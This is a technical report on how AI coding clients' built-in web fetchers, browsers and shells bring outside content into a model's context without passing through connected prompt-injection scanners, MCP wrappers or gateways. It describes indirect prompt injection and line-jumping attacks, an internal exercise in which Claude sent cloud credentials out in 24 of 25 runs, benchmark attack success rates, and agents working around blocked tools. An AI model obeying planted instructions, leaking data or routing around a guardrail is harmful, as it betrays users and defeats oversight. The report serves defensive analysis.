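# Built-in AI client tools that bypass guardrails: web fetchers, browsers and shells

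## How outside content reaches a model through an AI client

An AI client is a program that runs a language model in a loop, offers it tools, executes its tool calls and returns the results. Examples include Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant for the terminal, and OpenAI's Codex CLI. Both come with built-in tools, such as a shell or a web fetcher, and users can connect more. Some users connect a guardrail tool that checks web pages or files for text that might mislead the model. This guardrail inspects only the content that passes through it, and the client's built-in tools bring in content without going through it.

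Suppose a Claude Code user who worries about hostile web pages adds a scanner such as *mcp-airlock-crunchtools*, a package from PyPI, the public index of Python software. A few lines of configuration give the client six more tools, including `safe_fetch`, which downloads a page, strips out hidden markup and invisible characters, and fails if it detects planted instructions. The user then asks for a summary of a page without naming a tool. If the model calls WebFetch, Claude Code's built-in fetcher, the client downloads the page itself and the scanner never runs. The user gets a summary either way and has little reason to check which tool fetched the page. According to Anthropic's tools reference, the client's auto mode normally skips even the permission prompt that would otherwise appear before a fetch.

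The scanner checks a page only if the model chooses it over the built-in WebFetch tool. An unofficial guide to the client's tools on Mintlify, a documentation host, includes the advice to prefer a connected fetcher over WebFetch where one exists, so the model may well pick the scanner. But the user wanted every page checked, and the model may still use WebFetch for some of them.

### The tool loop

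A language model produces text. It cannot open a web page or run a command. Anthropic's *How tool use works* sets out the arrangement as a contract in which the model emits a structured request and other code carries it out. For tools that the client runs, the loop goes like this:

1. The client sends the model the user's message together with a list of tools. Each entry gives a tool's name, a description and the arguments it takes.
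2. The model emits either a final answer or a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and values for its arguments.
3. The client runs the tool.
4. The client adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model emits an answer and no further call.

A model's context is all the text it receives when it produces its next output, including the user's words, the standing instructions, the tool list and the results of earlier calls.

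*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), describes one round of this. The model emits a call to the shell with the command `cat README.md`, which prints a file. Codex runs the command and appends the file's text to the input for the next request, regardless of who wrote the file. Each request resends the entire previous prompt unchanged, followed by the new material. A sentence that enters the context at the third call is still in the prompt at the thirtieth, unless the conversation has grown so long that the client has replaced it with a condensed version.

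### One list, several paths

A built-in tool ships with the client, while a connected tool comes from outside, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets a client discover and call tools offered by separate servers. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, and the latest specification dates from 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) uses "host" for what this report calls a client, and "client" for a connector inside the host.

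The model receives built-in and connected tools in one list and can call either kind in the same way. The shortened list that Bolin prints has four entries: a shell and a planning tool that come with Codex, a web search that comes with OpenAI's model service, and a weather forecast from an MCP server in the user's own configuration. Eric, in *Claude Code Demystified*, traced a Claude Code session and also found a single list, in which the connected tools come after the built-in ones and have a prefix on their names.

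Clients do not always present built-in tools and MCP tools to the model in the same way. Tool definitions take up room in the context, so clients have begun to hold some of them back. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the context holds only the names of MCP tools and the instructions from their servers until the model uses a specific tool. Copilot CLI, GitHub's terminal assistant, does something similar, and GitHub's *Tool search* lists the client's built-in tools among the few that are always ready.

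Once the model has emitted a call, the resemblance between the tools ends, because the results come back by different paths.

| Where the tool runs | Example | Path of the result |
|---|---|---|
| In the client | Codex's shell, Claude Code's WebFetch | From the client straight into the context |
| On the model provider's servers | Web search and web fetch in Anthropic's API | Into the context on the provider's side, before the response reaches the client |
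| In a separate MCP server | The weather forecast in Bolin's list | From the server to the client as an MCP message, then into the context |

The MCP specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), gives the example of a request for the weather in New York, which the server answers with plain text describing the temperature and sky conditions. A guardrail on that path can examine the text before the model receives it. It cannot examine a page that WebFetch downloads, because that page never becomes an MCP message. Tools that run on the provider's servers are even harder to guard. Anthropic's servers run the search or fetch and pass the output to the model, sometimes several times, and the developer's program usually receives the results only afterwards.

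A client that never passes its own fetches through an MCP server still follows the protocol. According to the overview from Model Context Protocol (2026), MCP covers only the exchange of context, and each application decides how to manage the context it has.

Guardrails built into a client can also fail to cover outside tools. Codex runs its shell in a sandbox, which means the operating system limits the files and network a process can reach. Bolin states that this sandbox covers only the shell that Codex provides, and that tools from MCP servers must enforce their own guardrails. So even if a client confines its own shell and a scanner checks its own fetches, the scanner can run outside the sandbox and the client's fetches can go unscanned.

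### External content and indirect prompt injection

External content is text or files written by someone other than the user or the operator (whoever sets up the client, often an employer). Web pages are the obvious example, but files on the user's own disk can be external content too, such as the README of a package the user downloaded.

A channel is any route by which external content can enter the model's context. Channels include fetchers, browsers, file readers, shell commands that print a stranger's file, and connected tools that return other people's comments. A second scanner, Pkg Stats' *mcp-safe-fetch*, is accordingly designed to cover more than web pages, with counterparts to three of Claude Code's built-in tools (WebFetch, Read and Bash).

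In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in external content, and a model may follow them when it reads that content. The attack is indirect because the attacker never addresses the model; the user's request usually brings the content in. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns that an attack may also be possible without any direct input from the user.

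Trusting a tool is not a reason to trust what it returns. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes its malware checks and then loads a poisoned README into the model's context. The connector fetches the file it is supposed to, but the file's author is hostile.

### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Databases once had a version of this problem, which programmers reliably solved by sending the command and the values separately, so that the database never interprets a value as a command. A language model has no such separate input. Software converts the entire prompt, including the user's request and the fetched page, into a single sequence of tokens, the integers that represent pieces of text. Google (2026), in guidance for developers of browser agents, concludes that nobody can guarantee safety inside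 the model itself.

Labels help to a degree. In Codex, each message has a role that indicates how much weight it deserves, with system instructions ranked above the developer's and the developer's above the user's. Tool output has its own type. Training makes a model likely to follow these labels but doesn't guarantee it, whereas a database engine enforces the separation of commands and values.

A harder problem, which better labels would not solve, is that people often want the model to follow instructions in external content. "Set this project up the way its README describes" is an ordinary request, but it requires the model to follow directions in a stranger's file. The wording of those directions may not show whether they serve the user's purpose or were planted to serve someone else's.

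Models have become much better at resisting indirect prompt injection. Anthropic reports that, on a benchmark from the AI security testing company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeed roughly 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. These are a vendor's figures for its own model, and Anthropic has since released newer models. The higher figure matters more to a defender, because an attacker who fails once can usually try again. Anthropic itself concludes that protection in the model "can't stand alone", and Gavish writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem one solves and moves on from.

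### How common planted instructions are

Google's threat intelligence teams searched the public web for planted instructions and published their findings in April 2026. They used Common Crawl, an archive of the English-speaking web with monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages each. They first used pattern matching to find pages with suspicious phrases, such as a command to ignore one's instructions. Gemini, Google's model, then classified the intent of the suspicious text and whether it fit the page's subject. Finally, people reviewed the classified results. The teams needed this much filtering because a simple search mostly returned harmless research papers, teaching posts and security articles about prompt injection.

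Much of what survived the filter was not malicious either. Pranksters had left invisible notes telling AI readers to change their tone. Some site owners wanted summaries to include extra context, others wanted to keep AI agents away, and businesses tried to get assistants to promote them over their rivals. Google found a small number of attempts to steal data, none of them advanced, and some pages with commands to delete the files on the user's machine. It thought the deletion commands were unlikely to succeed and attributed most of the activity to individual site owners running experiments or pranks.

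SecurityWeek reported the widely repeated 32% figure as an increase in malicious injection attempts between November 2025 and February 2026. Google more narrowly described a 32% relative increase in the malicious category, based on repeated scans of different versions of the archive. Google counted detections on archived pages and did not count attacks on running agents, successful or not.

Google gives no absolute numbers. The rise could be from 100 detections to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200, which would warrant different levels of alarm. Google also doesn't say whether it corrected for the size of the snapshots, and a snapshot of three billion pages is 50% larger than one of two billion. The figure is therefore some evidence of a trend, but almost no evidence of the scale of the problem.

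Google's scan very probably missed some injections. Common Crawl skips sites that require a login, including most social media, and a search for popular phrases will not catch unusual ones. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Forcepoint, a security company that ran its own search, found the same injection templates on multiple domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling. Neither company found evidence of a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Google expects the attacks to grow in number and skill because agents have become more valuable targets and attackers can now automate their work. The latest data behind this forecast are from February 2026.

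### What may enter, and what the agent may do

Defenders have to decide what may enter the context and what the agent may do once it is there. A scanner for web pages controls what enters. A sandbox limits what the agent can do, as does egress control, which restricts the outside addresses that a process may contact. Some settings do both. For example, a deny rule that removes the web fetcher from a client closes a channel for outside content and removes one of the agent's capabilities.

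Controlling which outside content reaches a model cannot stop every attack. In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked a colleague into launching Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine setup work but included a step to send the machine's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instructions came from the user, a check on external content would have had nothing to inspect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access work in such a case.

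Limits on what an agent can do also leave some harms uncovered. Some businesses in Google's scan used injections to get assistants to promote them. If one of these works, the agent writes a skewed recommendation, which a sandbox does not prevent. Other attacks use permissions that the agent needs for its work. Anthropic observes that when a poisoned result leads an agent to send data out, the log shows a successful, authorised call, with no sign of the attack to find afterwards. The company therefore leans towards inspecting results before they enter the context, despite the added delay, and wants results from network-enabled tools scanned as rigorously as web pages.

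The user who installed a scanner was trying to control what content gets in, which is the main subject from here on. This is harder to do piecemeal than controlling what goes out, because a content check works only on the channels where it is installed, while a block on outgoing traffic works however the bad text got in.

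## What a guardrail on connected tools can inspect

People attach content checks to connected tools in three ways. They can install a guarded replacement for a built-in tool, as the user with the web scanner did. They can put a wrapper between the client and one MCP server. An organisation can also run a gateway, which is a proxy in front of many servers. Each design puts the check at a different point between the outside author and the model, so each check has different text to inspect.

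### A guarded replacement tool

A replacement tool does the job of a built-in tool on its own server. With *mcp-airlock-crunchtools*, the scanner from the opening example, a fetch goes like this:

1. The model emits a call to `safe_fetch` with a web address.
2. The client sends the call to the scanner's server as an MCP message.
3. The server requests the page and receives the website's raw reply.
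4. The server cleans the page, converts it to lightly formatted text and returns that text to the client.
5. The client adds the cleaned text to the context.

The scanner therefore has the page as the website sent it, including markup that a browser would never display, which is the main strength of the design. If a page contains a sentence in white type on a white background, the raw markup shows that the author hid it. A later check, which receives only the converted text, would get the same sentence with no sign that a human reader couldn't see it.

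According to its developer's description on PyPI, version 0.2.2 of the scanner cleans pages in two layers. The first runs each page through seven stages of fixed code, so the same page always gives the same result. It strips hidden markup, invisible characters, encoded payloads, web addresses that could carry data out, and the delimiters that separate the parts of a model's prompt. Attackers can use these delimiters to make planted text look like a new message from the user.

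`safe_fetch` uses only this first layer. `quarantine_fetch` also sends the cleaned page to a separate model, a small version of Google's Gemini, which extracts the content. A planted instruction can still fool this model, but it has no tools or memory, so it can't run a command or carry the instruction over to the next page. At worst, it writes a bad extract. That extract then goes to the main model, which does have tools, so this limits the damage but doesn't guarantee clean text.

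When they detect an injection, `safe_fetch` fails and `quarantine_fetch` issues a warning, so a user who wants pages blocked outright gets the weaker detection. Two optional settings affect the second layer. One caps the text sent to the separate model, at 100,000 characters in the sample configuration. The other sets a fallback, either "layer1" or "fail", presumably for when the separate model is unavailable. With "layer1", a page could get through after being checked only against the fixed rules.

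*Defending Your Agents Against Adversarial Trajectory Guidance (And Other Gnarly Things)* (fatherlinux, 2026) describes an expanded version of the project, now called Trentina. It has three layers, with a classifier called Prompt Guard 2 between the fixed rules and the separate model, and it now inspects failed requests too. HTTP status codes 415 and 406 always trigger a security advisory, because legitimate websites almost never return them to a browser-like reader. For other 4xx errors, such as 403, Trentina runs the error page's text through all three layers. It also records redirects and warns the model when a request for a page ends at a ZIP archive or a PDF.

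With these additions, the tool inspects its whole exchange with the website. It now returns an advisory instead of an error, because agents tend to work around errors by using another tool. In fatherlinux's trials with Claude Opus 5, the advisory kept the model from trying another tool.

Another addition, `quarantine_scan_dir`, scans a folder for Python files that share a name with a standard module, because Python might load those files instead of the real module. It can find files that arrived through the shell, which the guarded fetchers never handled. But it only helps if the model calls it before running code in that folder.

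Trentina's tool descriptions now also include an instruction not to retry a flagged address with any other tool. fatherlinux writes that this text is in the model's system prompt on every call, but that depends on the client. Claude Code normally doesn't load the descriptions of connected tools until the model uses one, so the model may get the instruction too late. Nothing enforces the instruction even when the model has read it.

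Installing a guarded tool adds a checked channel but leaves the existing unchecked ones in place. The Claude Code configuration that the developer gives on PyPI consists of one server entry with the command that starts the scanner. It doesn't change WebFetch, the file reader or the shell. Pages that the model fetches with the scanner are safer than they would otherwise be, but those other channels remain unchecked. The other scanner, *mcp-safe-fetch*, accepts parameters compatible with those of Claude Code's own tools and returns output in the same format, according to Pkg Stats. This makes it easy to use in place of the built-in tools, but someone still has to make that change.

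The new channel also brings its own risks, because a fetching server requests addresses that the model supplies, and planted text can influence the model's choice. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, cites public reports of fetching and browser servers that could reach internal network services this way. It recommends checking the actual network address when the server connects, and again after any redirect.

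### A wrapper around one server

Connected servers can be a source of hostile text. Syed notes that some MCP tools return outside content to the model without cleaning it, and a malicious server can attack before the model calls a tool. It puts instructions in its tool descriptions, which the client loads into the context. Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* calls this "line jumping" and introduces *mcp-context-protector*, a wrapper that defends against it.

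According to Trail of Bits' project page, the user gives the wrapper the real server's launch command or web address and configures the client to connect to the wrapper. When the client requests the list of tools, the wrapper gets it from the server and forwards the approved entries. When the model calls a tool, the client sends the call through the wrapper to the server, and the result returns the same way.

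The wrapper can inspect every MCP message in both directions: descriptions, server instructions, arguments and results. If the server downloads a web page to answer a call, the wrapper receives only the server's version of the page, not the raw markup.

Unlike a replacement tool, a wrapper adds a check to an existing channel. Once the client connects to a server only through the wrapper, it no longer has an unchecked connection to that server. Trail of Bits would ideally have people wrap every MCP server in every application. This would cover the connected servers, but not WebFetch or the shell.

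The wrapper protects users mainly by pinning tool descriptions. When the user adds a new server, the wrapper blocks all of its features and withholds even the descriptions from the client. Once the user has read and approved the descriptions in a separate command-line program, the wrapper stores the approved version. If a tool's description or parameters later change, or a new tool appears, the wrapper blocks that tool until the user approves it. If the server's general instructions change, it blocks the whole server. A one-off scan at installation would miss malicious changes introduced in a later update.

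A server's approval applies only to its exact launch command or web address. Even a trivial change to the command means the server is treated as new and must be reviewed again, according to Glama's *mcp-context-protector* page, which reproduces the project's documentation.

Pinning protects against altered descriptions but doesn't check results. A weather server can keep its approved description word for word and still return a forecast with planted instructions in it. The wrapper can scan results for such instructions, but only if the user launches it with a guardrail provider, such as Meta's LlamaFirewall. Pinning works without one. If the provider flags a result, the wrapper quarantines it and sends the client an error message. The user can then read the quarantined text and release it if it was a false alarm.

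There is also an optional filter for terminal control codes, which can hide text on the user's screen. It replaces the invisible character that begins each code with the letters ESC, so the user can see that a code was there.

Trail of Bits notes that the wrapper is itself an MCP server, so it doesn't receive the conversation. It can check whether a result looks like an attack, but not whether a call fits what the user asked for. LlamaFirewall's AlignmentCheck does check calls against the user's request, but it needs the full message history, so it can't run in the wrapper. The model could pass the history to the wrapper, but Trail of Bits considered this a bad idea because it would break one security control to build another.

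The other limit is alert fatigue. Some servers change their tools often, and a user who has to approve every change may stop reading closely or turn the wrapper off. The company recommends central review by security engineers for such servers.

### A gateway in front of many servers

Cloudflare, the internet infrastructure company, connects its internal agents to 27 MCP servers through a single portal. The servers were read-only at first, so agents could search tickets and code but not change them. *WriteGuard* (Roe-Meschke and Johnson) describes the layer that Cloudflare added to the portal before giving agents more write access.

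They wanted central control because they "could not count on client-side controls". Their examples are skills, which are packaged instructions for an agent, and elicitation prompts, which ask the user for input. Both behave differently from client to client, and users can disable them. A gateway runs on the company's own servers, so the user's settings don't affect it.

Each tool has a risk tier and an on/off switch, and WriteGuard consults them when a call arrives. Three calls to GitLab, a service for managing code, show what happens next:

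- **Reading a proposed code change** is in the read-only tier. WriteGuard passes the call through unchanged.
- **Adding a comment** is a contained write. WriteGuard adds a label to the comment that identifies the agent, lets the call proceed and records it in an audit log.
- **Merging the change** is critical, because at Cloudflare a merge typically triggers deployment. The company has switched this tool off for agents, so WriteGuard blocks the call before any of the tool's code runs and logs the attempt.

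WriteGuard bases its decisions on the tool's name, its arguments, the user's identity and the agent's session. Tool results pass through the same portal, so a gateway there could scan them too, but Roe-Meschke and Johnson describe no such scan. If a stranger has planted instructions in a proposed code change, the model receives them in full, though WriteGuard may still block a merge the model attempts as a result. WriteGuard restricts the agent's actions, but it won't help a company filter the content that enters the model's context.

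WriteGuard's rules also apply only to calls that go through the portal. Suppose an engineer's agent has a built-in shell that can reach GitLab with the engineer's credentials. A merge from that shell would bypass WriteGuard and leave no entry in the audit log. GitLab would still enforce the engineer's permissions, but those may well allow the merge.

### What GatewayBench measures

*GATEWAYBENCH* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares seven gateways in their default configurations, focusing mainly on how each presents its tools. Four are "flattened", meaning they give the model the complete list of tools (AgentCore, Agentgateway, LiteLLM and Lunar MCPX). The other three, Enkrypt, Strata and Bifrost, are "hierarchical", meaning they give the model a few tools for looking up the others it needs.

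The main experiments used 450 simulated tasks in customer relations, finance and travel. A third were harmless, a third had a malicious user, and a third had a harmless user and an indirect attack. The researchers added 0, 500, 1,000 or 1,500 irrelevant tools, which had real descriptions but no working code. They ran GPT-5.1, an older OpenAI model, in two clients: the OpenAI Agents SDK, a library for building agents, and OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. They ran GPT-5.4 only in the SDK. Each result comes from a single run.

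These are the averages with no tools added:

| Model and client | Gateways | Harmless tasks completed | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, Agents SDK | Flattened | 75.3% | 60.5% |
| GPT-5.1, Agents SDK | Hierarchical | 47.5% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.4, Agents SDK | Flattened | 87.2% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.4, Agents SDK | Hierarchical | 85.1% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.1, OpenClaw | Flattened | 86.7% | 42.5% |
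| GPT-5.1, OpenClaw | Hierarchical | 71.8% | 15.6% |

The GPT-5.4 rows are the fairest comparison, because those agents are about equally competent behind either type of gateway. GPT-5.1 in the SDK looks much safer behind a hierarchical gateway, but it also fails more than half of its harmless tasks, and behind Enkrypt it completes only 23.3% of them. An agent that can't find its tools also can't carry out an attacker's instructions, and Zheng and colleagues warn against interpreting this as security.

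With GPT-5.4, hierarchical gateways do have an advantage over flattened ones, but almost entirely against tool injections. These attacks hide instructions in the tools themselves, for instance in a description, and made up 102 of the 150 indirect attacks. The other 48 were environment injections, which hide instructions in the data that tools return, such as an email or a product review. Tool injections succeeded about 31% of the time behind hierarchical gateways and between 45% and 54% behind flattened ones, depending on the number of added tools. For environment injections, the success rates for the two gateway types stayed within about 3 percentage points of each other.

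Zheng and colleagues explain that a hierarchical gateway gives the model fewer tool descriptions, so a malicious one is less likely to reach it. Bifrost, which had the lowest rate of successful tool injections with GPT-5.4 (roughly 20%, against 41% for Enkrypt), also shortens its descriptions to save tokens. As a side effect, this sometimes cuts off the malicious part without using a detector.

The choice of gateway made little difference to environment injection, the kind that matters to a user worried about hostile web pages. Tool results pass through a gateway, which could scan them, just as *mcp-context-protector* can for a single server. The paper's explanation for the small difference, that a gateway controls which tools enter the context but not what an environment returns, is therefore too strong as a general claim. The benchmark didn't compare gateways with scanning on and off, so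 it offers no evidence about how much scanning would help.

The attacks come from an earlier benchmark, *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026). An automated attacker refined each attack for up to ten rounds until it worked on a stand-in agent. The paper's example of a stand-in is GPT-5.1 in the OpenAI Agents SDK, which is also the base configuration in the gateway study, so the 60.5% in the first row is probably too high. The figures for hierarchical gateways may be too low, because the attacks were fixed in advance. An attacker who knew that Bifrost shortens descriptions could put the instructions somewhere else.

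Zheng and colleagues route the tools for each task through the gateway, but they never state whether they switched off the clients' own tools, so the agents may have been able to use tools outside it. This matters little for the SDK, where the developer decides which tools an agent gets, but OpenClaw has a default tool set. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) describes how OpenClaw's model can run commands, handle files and make outbound network requests. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) tested OpenClaw as installed and found that it reaches Google services through a command-line program, which an MCP gateway would not cover. Other benchmarks are more explicit about built-in tools. *Claw-Eval* (2026), for example, lists the 11 that its agents receive, including code execution and web access.

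The scores describe attacks that arrive through the gateway, whether or not the researchers left OpenClaw's own tools on. If the tools were off, the tested agent had fewer channels than an ordinary user's. If they were on, the attacks were still in material that the agent reached through the gateway, and the tools may explain part of OpenClaw's better performance on harmless tasks. The 15.6% in the last row therefore does not estimate how often an attacker could hijack an ordinary OpenClaw installation that also browses the web by itself.

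### Missed detections and absent checks

A guardrail can inspect planted instructions and wrongly pass them, which is a missed detection, or the instructions can reach the model without being inspected, which is an absent check. Either way the context is poisoned, but the two failures need very different fixes.

Missed detections are a serious problem for every scanner described here. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* points out that many filters use a second model to read the text, and that someone who can trick the main model may be able to trick the filter too. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* cites tests by Nasr and colleagues in which human attackers got past all 12 defences they tried. Most of Trentina's later development has gone into better classifiers and additional layers, which can reduce misses.

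A better classifier doesn't help with pages the scanner never inspects. Suppose, for illustration, that a scanner catches 90% of the poisoned pages it inspects, and that the model uses it for 70% of its fetches. Out of 100 poisoned pages, the scanner catches 63 and misses 7, and the other 30 reach the model uninspected. A perfect classifier would catch 7 more pages, while getting the model to use the existing scanner for every fetch would catch 27 more.

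Text can pass through a guardrail without being checked. *mcp-context-protector* forwards results unscanned when it has no provider, and WriteGuard passes read-only calls straight through. A defender who has confirmed that traffic goes through a guardrail still has to find out which checks the guardrail runs.

The two failures also leave different evidence. If the guardrail keeps logs, a missed detection still leaves an entry for the page, and the defender can run the page through a better scanner. An absent check leaves no entry, so a log that shows no attacks might mean that none came or that the model was using WebFetch. Trentina's ancestor has a tool for session statistics, `quarantine_stats`, but a scanner can count only the pages it received. To find the others, the defender has to compare the guardrail's log with the client's record of tool calls and know which of the client's tools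 can bring in outside text.

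## How built-in fetchers, browsers and shells bring in content

A defender who wants to find the pages that a scanner never received has to know how each built-in tool gets its content. Four questions cover most of what matters:

- Which machine makes the request?
- What happens to the content before the model reads it?
- Whose login does the request use?
- Which control outside the client could inspect the content?

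An MCP gateway can rarely inspect what built-in tools fetch, since they don't send their requests through it. A network proxy, a server that an organisation places between its own machines and the internet, may be able to. Most web traffic is encrypted, however. McCanna explains in *Inspecting Claude Code’s Network Traffic with Linux Namespaces and MITM Proxying* that encryption hides the full address, the headers and the page, but leaves the site's hostname (such as example.com) readable. To inspect pages, a proxy has to decrypt the traffic, and the organisation must first configure its machines to accept the proxy's certificate.

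### Claude Code's web fetcher

To use WebFetch, the model supplies a web address and a prompt describing what it wants from the page. Anthropic's tools reference and Anthropic's *Data usage* together give this sequence:

1. The client sends the site's hostname to Anthropic, which checks it against a blocklist.
2. The client requests the page. It identifies itself as "Claude-User" and tells the site that it prefers Markdown, a lightly formatted kind of text, to HTML.
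3. If the site sends HTML anyway, the client converts it to Markdown.
4. For most fetches, the client gives the prompt and the page's text, up to 100,000 characters at a time, to a model in a separate call.
5. The main model receives the answer from that call.

The page request comes from the machine that runs the client. McCanna suggests testing this by capturing the client's traffic while it fetches a page and checking whether it connects directly to the site's hostname or only to Anthropic. Later in the series, McCanna decrypts the traffic and describes a WebFetch request whose response contains the full page. A blogger, cncsmonster, also reports that the client downloads the page itself and contacts Anthropic only for the blocklist check and the extraction. An organisation's decrypting proxy could therefore inspect the whole page, even though the main model receives only an answer about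 it.

Claude Code's cloud sessions, however, run in virtual machines that Anthropic manages. Their outbound traffic goes through Anthropic's own security proxy, not the user's.

Anthropic describes WebFetch as "lossy by design". The answer may omit anything the prompt doesn't mention, even if the page covers it in detail. This can help against planted instructions. For example, if the prompt requests a library's installation steps, the extraction model may well leave out an instruction planted in the page's comments section because it has nothing to do with installation. But the extraction model can also follow the planted instruction, and if the attacker has disguised it as an installation step, even an accurate extract will include it.

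Anthropic's security page lists the extraction among Claude Code's safeguards against prompt injection. In another version of the page, Anthropic says more strongly that web fetch uses a separate context window "to avoid injecting potentially malicious prompts". The arrangement resembles Trentina's separate model and isn't new. For *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools*, Mikhail (2025) watched the tool at runtime and found it returned only the answer and a little information about the fetch. Anthropic doesn't specify which fetches fall outside "most", so a defender can't assume that the main model never receives a page's own text.

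If a WebFetch answer seems incomplete, Anthropic advises fetching again with a more specific prompt or getting the unprocessed page with `curl`, a command-line download program, through Claude Code's Bash tool. WebFetch also refuses addresses on the user's own machine and bare intranet names, and its error message includes an instruction for the model to use `curl` for local servers. A page fetched with `curl` skips both the blocklist check and the extraction call, so the model gets whatever the site sent, including any markup that a browser would hide from a human reader.

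WebFetch's other behaviours matter mainly to someone comparing logs. The client caches each response for 15 minutes by default, so three calls for the same address may leave only one request in a proxy's log. When a page redirects to a different host, WebFetch stops and gives the model the new address, and the model has to make a second call to fetch the page.

Anthropic describes the headers that WebFetch sends but mentions no cookies or passwords, so the tool presumably reads most pages without logging in. A possible exception is an artifact, a page that Claude publishes on claude.ai, which may be private. Claude Code can ask for separate approval to read one.

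A page's hostname doesn't reliably identify its author. WebFetch can read a built-in set of documentation sites without a permission prompt. Miggo's *CVE-2026-54316* describes a vulnerability that arose because the set included huggingface.co, where outsiders publish model repositories. WebFetch could therefore read an attacker's repository there without a prompt, just as it could the site's own documentation. An attacker who had already planted text in the context could also use such requests to send data out covertly. Anthropic's blocklist has a similar weakness, because its check receives only the hostname and can't distinguish between two authors on one site.

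### Search and fetch on the provider's servers

Claude Code's WebSearch tool sends the query to Anthropic's search backend, which may run up to eight searches before it returns a list of titles and addresses. To read a result, the model calls WebFetch, and the client downloads the page on the user's machine. Page owners write the titles, so these are external content too, but they leave far less room for planted instructions than a full page does.

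A network proxy can record that the client connected to Anthropic, but the client does that for every model call. If the proxy decrypts the connection, it could in principle identify the search results in the traffic. It can't block the search as a separate web request, because no such request leaves the user's network.

Anthropic's API has another tool for developers, called web fetch, which works very differently from Claude Code's WebFetch. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* shows that the developer lists the tool in the API request. Anthropic's servers then retrieve the page, so the page request doesn't go through the developer's gateway or proxy. Willison reports in *Claude API* that the tool extracts the "full text content" of a page and the text of PDFs. The model is therefore exposed to the whole document.

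Willison also quotes Anthropic's warning that the tool creates a risk of data theft when Claude handles untrusted input alongside sensitive data. To reduce the risk, Anthropic doesn't allow Claude to construct addresses dynamically, which makes it harder to smuggle data out inside an address. Claude still reads whatever the page contains.

Codex also gets its web results from its provider. Web search is on by default for local tasks, and OpenAI's *Config basics* lists three modes, to which OpenAI later added a fourth:

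- **Cached**, the default, serves results from an index that OpenAI maintains and doesn't fetch live pages.
- **Live** fetches current data from the web.
- **Disabled** turns the tool off.
- **Indexed** arrived with version 0.142.0 in June 2026. According to Vaughan (2026), in *Indexed Web Search*, it allows live searches but restricts direct page access to addresses that the server approves.

The default changes to live search if the user gives Codex full access to the machine, so a user who removes the sandbox to get around a shell problem also switches to a riskier kind of search, perhaps without realising it.

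OpenAI says the cache reduces exposure to instructions planted in arbitrary live pages, but it still advises users to treat the results as untrusted. A page that contained planted instructions when OpenAI indexed it still contains them in the cache. The cache makes it harder for an attacker to change a page at the last moment or serve a special version to AI agents. It also removes a source of evidence, because the site gets no request when the user's agent reads the stored copy.

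In Codex's default configuration, web content reaches the model even though the shell is offline. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that the agent runs with network access off by default, but this setting applies to the commands Codex runs. According to OpenAI, users can control web search separately, without giving those commands full network access.

OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes two separate controls that the company applies to its own staff. A configuration setting limits web fetches to OpenAI's cache, and a network policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. An organisation that copied only the network policy would leave the search tool's settings unchanged.

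The same separation exists in OpenAI's Agents API, a service for developers. An example in OpenAI's *Web search* gives an agent live web search and sets its environment to "none". The agent apparently has no machine to run commands on, but it can still search NASA's website and quote from it.

### Browsers

A fetcher downloads what a site sends, while a browser also runs the page's scripts. Some pages load most of their text with scripts, so a browser can give the model content that a simple fetch would miss. A browser can also give the model several kinds of content from one page.

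Claude Code uses the user's own browser through an extension called Claude in Chrome, which lets the model click, type and read the page's structure. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* adds that Claude can read error messages and network requests. A page's author controls much of this material. For example, a script can write any sentence to the browser's error console, where an ordinary visitor would not notice it but an agent debugging the page will read it.

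Browsers can also give the model screenshots. If a page displays an instruction as part of an image, the model can read it, but a scanner that searches text for suspicious phrases will miss it. To check screenshots, defenders need a scanner that can process images or convert them to text first.

The biggest difference between a browser and a fetcher is that the browser has the user's logins. Anthropic says Claude shares the browser's login state and can use any site where the user is signed in, such as Gmail, Google Docs or Notion. These sites can contain a lot of text by outsiders, since anyone can email the user and many people may comment on a shared document. A guarded fetcher without a login can't open the user's inbox, so it can't replace the browser for this work.

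Both Anthropic and OpenAI use site-level permissions to control browsing. According to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, Codex asks by default before it uses a new site, and the user can allow the site for one chat or permanently. These permissions can keep an agent away from a bank's website, but they do little about hostile text on an approved site, because a user who approves a webmail service approves every current and future message in the inbox.

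A project's settings file can't turn on the browser in Claude Code, because anyone can write such a file and a downloaded repository could otherwise connect Claude to the user's browser. In auto mode, if Claude Code's classifier approves a browser call, the browser extension normally skips its own check of the site. Anthropic says the extension has safety classifiers "but is still risky".

OpenAI also gives Codex a browser inside its app. OpenAI's *In-app browser* describes it as a tool for public pages and local development, with no access to the user's cookies, existing tabs or signed-in pages. Codex can take screenshots, inspect pages and download their assets. Planted instructions on a public page work just as well in this browser as in Chrome, but a hijacked agent can't use it to read the user's email. OpenAI warns users of both browsers to treat page content as untrusted.

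With Chrome, Codex can also add relevant entries from the user's browsing history to its context. It asks for permission each time, with no option to always allow it. The entries may include internal addresses and search terms from other devices. The main worry is that this data could leak, since OpenAI warns that a malicious page could increase the risk that Codex copies it somewhere the user didn't intend.

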